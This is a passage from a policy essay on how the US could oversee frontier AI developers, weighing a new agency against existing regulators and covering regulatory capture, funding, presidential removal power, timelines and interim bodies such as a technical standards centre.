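They still disagree about how to fill the gap. Corrigan and Daniels prefer targeted powers for particular harms, while Ramzanali and Lenhart expect such powers to add to the debt. But a gap in authority does not by itself justify a new organisation, because Congress could give an existing department the power to demand documents from AI developers, inspect their internal systems and block a release. That would be quicker than building an agency, but the department would have to divide its money and attention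 between this work and its older duties.

Europe's experience also shows that assigning duties clearly can still leave gaps in oversight. National authorities supervise the tool for sorting job applications, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their single point of contact. A national authority that suspects a developer's own chatbot breaks the rules can ask the AI Office to act. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will, and the developer may have released its next model by then.

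### Who can put pressure on the regulator?

A regulator can come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call capture. An AI commission would be at particular risk because it would deal with a few very rich companies and probably hire many of its experts from them. A regulator that oversees many industries depends less on any one of them.

Existing regulators can also lack expertise. The FAA let Boeing employees approve much of the evidence for the 737 MAX because they knew more about the aircraft than FAA staff did. Reviewers of frontier models would face the same shortage of knowledge, whether they worked for an existing agency or a new one.

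The way a regulator is funded can strengthen or weaken its independence. If companies pay voluntarily, they can threaten to stop after an unwelcome finding. A compulsory fee set by law removes that threat. Sunstein considers funding his commission through such a fee on AI companies but doesn't decide whether it is a good idea. In the EU, the developer of a high-risk system pays for its assessment, and the AI Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules. Under the White House accord, by contrast, each company chooses its own auditor, who may worry about losing the contract.

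Pressure can also come from politicians. Until recently, Congress could bar a president from firing the heads of some agencies over decisions he disliked. According to Gadinis, the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended this protection for every agency except the Federal Reserve. He concludes that any AI agency would answer to the White House. Sunstein also doubts that Congress can still create an independent commission. He suggests that a president could publicly promise not to fire its members without good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise.

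The president's power to fire commissioners is a serious problem for a new commission, but it isn't a reason to prefer existing agencies, whose leaders are now no better protected. It may even strengthen the case for a detailed law. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who argue that regulation by presidential decision is less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules. The president could still fire a commissioner who refused to block a model. But if the law required published reasons, rather than an unpublished letter like the one Anthropic received, and let the developer go to court, the replacement would have to defend the decision in public.

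Gadinis's independent standard-setter would avoid some presidential control, since the president couldn't fire its members. But an official who works for the president would still have to enforce its standard on companies. The president could therefore block enforcement, but would find it harder to rewrite the standard.

### How long would it take?

Corrigan and colleagues expected a new AI agency to need years to hire staff and establish itself in Washington. They were probably right, since the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026. A new standard-setter might be no faster, because the accounting committee took 28 years to become independent.

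But existing agencies can also take years to use powers they already have, as the FAA has with neural networks, partly because the problem is hard. An argument about the near term weakens over time. If Congress had created an agency in July 2024, when Corrigan and colleagues published their study, it might be doing useful work by now. They never suggested that the government had to choose between new and existing agencies, and Congress can start building a new one while the old ones do what they can.

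Congress is unlikely to create a strong AI oversight body now. Any law must survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation. When the White House announced its industry accord, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

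Some people would therefore start with something smaller. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants a bipartisan commission to work out what the government's role should be, as earlier commissions did after the Cold War and the attacks of September 11, 2001. She would require independent reviewers inside AI companies without waiting for the commission's report. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants Congress to rebuild the technical advisory office it closed in 1995, which would advise lawmakers but not regulate anyone.

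A central technical service for regulators should also be easier to create than a commission, because it needs money and staff but no power over companies. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June 2026, includes a Center for AI Standards and Innovation alongside rules on transparency and independent verification. Such a centre could help the FAA assess a neural network while Congress debates whether to create a regulator. If it found a frontier model dangerous, it could warn the developer and the government, but another body would need the legal power to stop the release.
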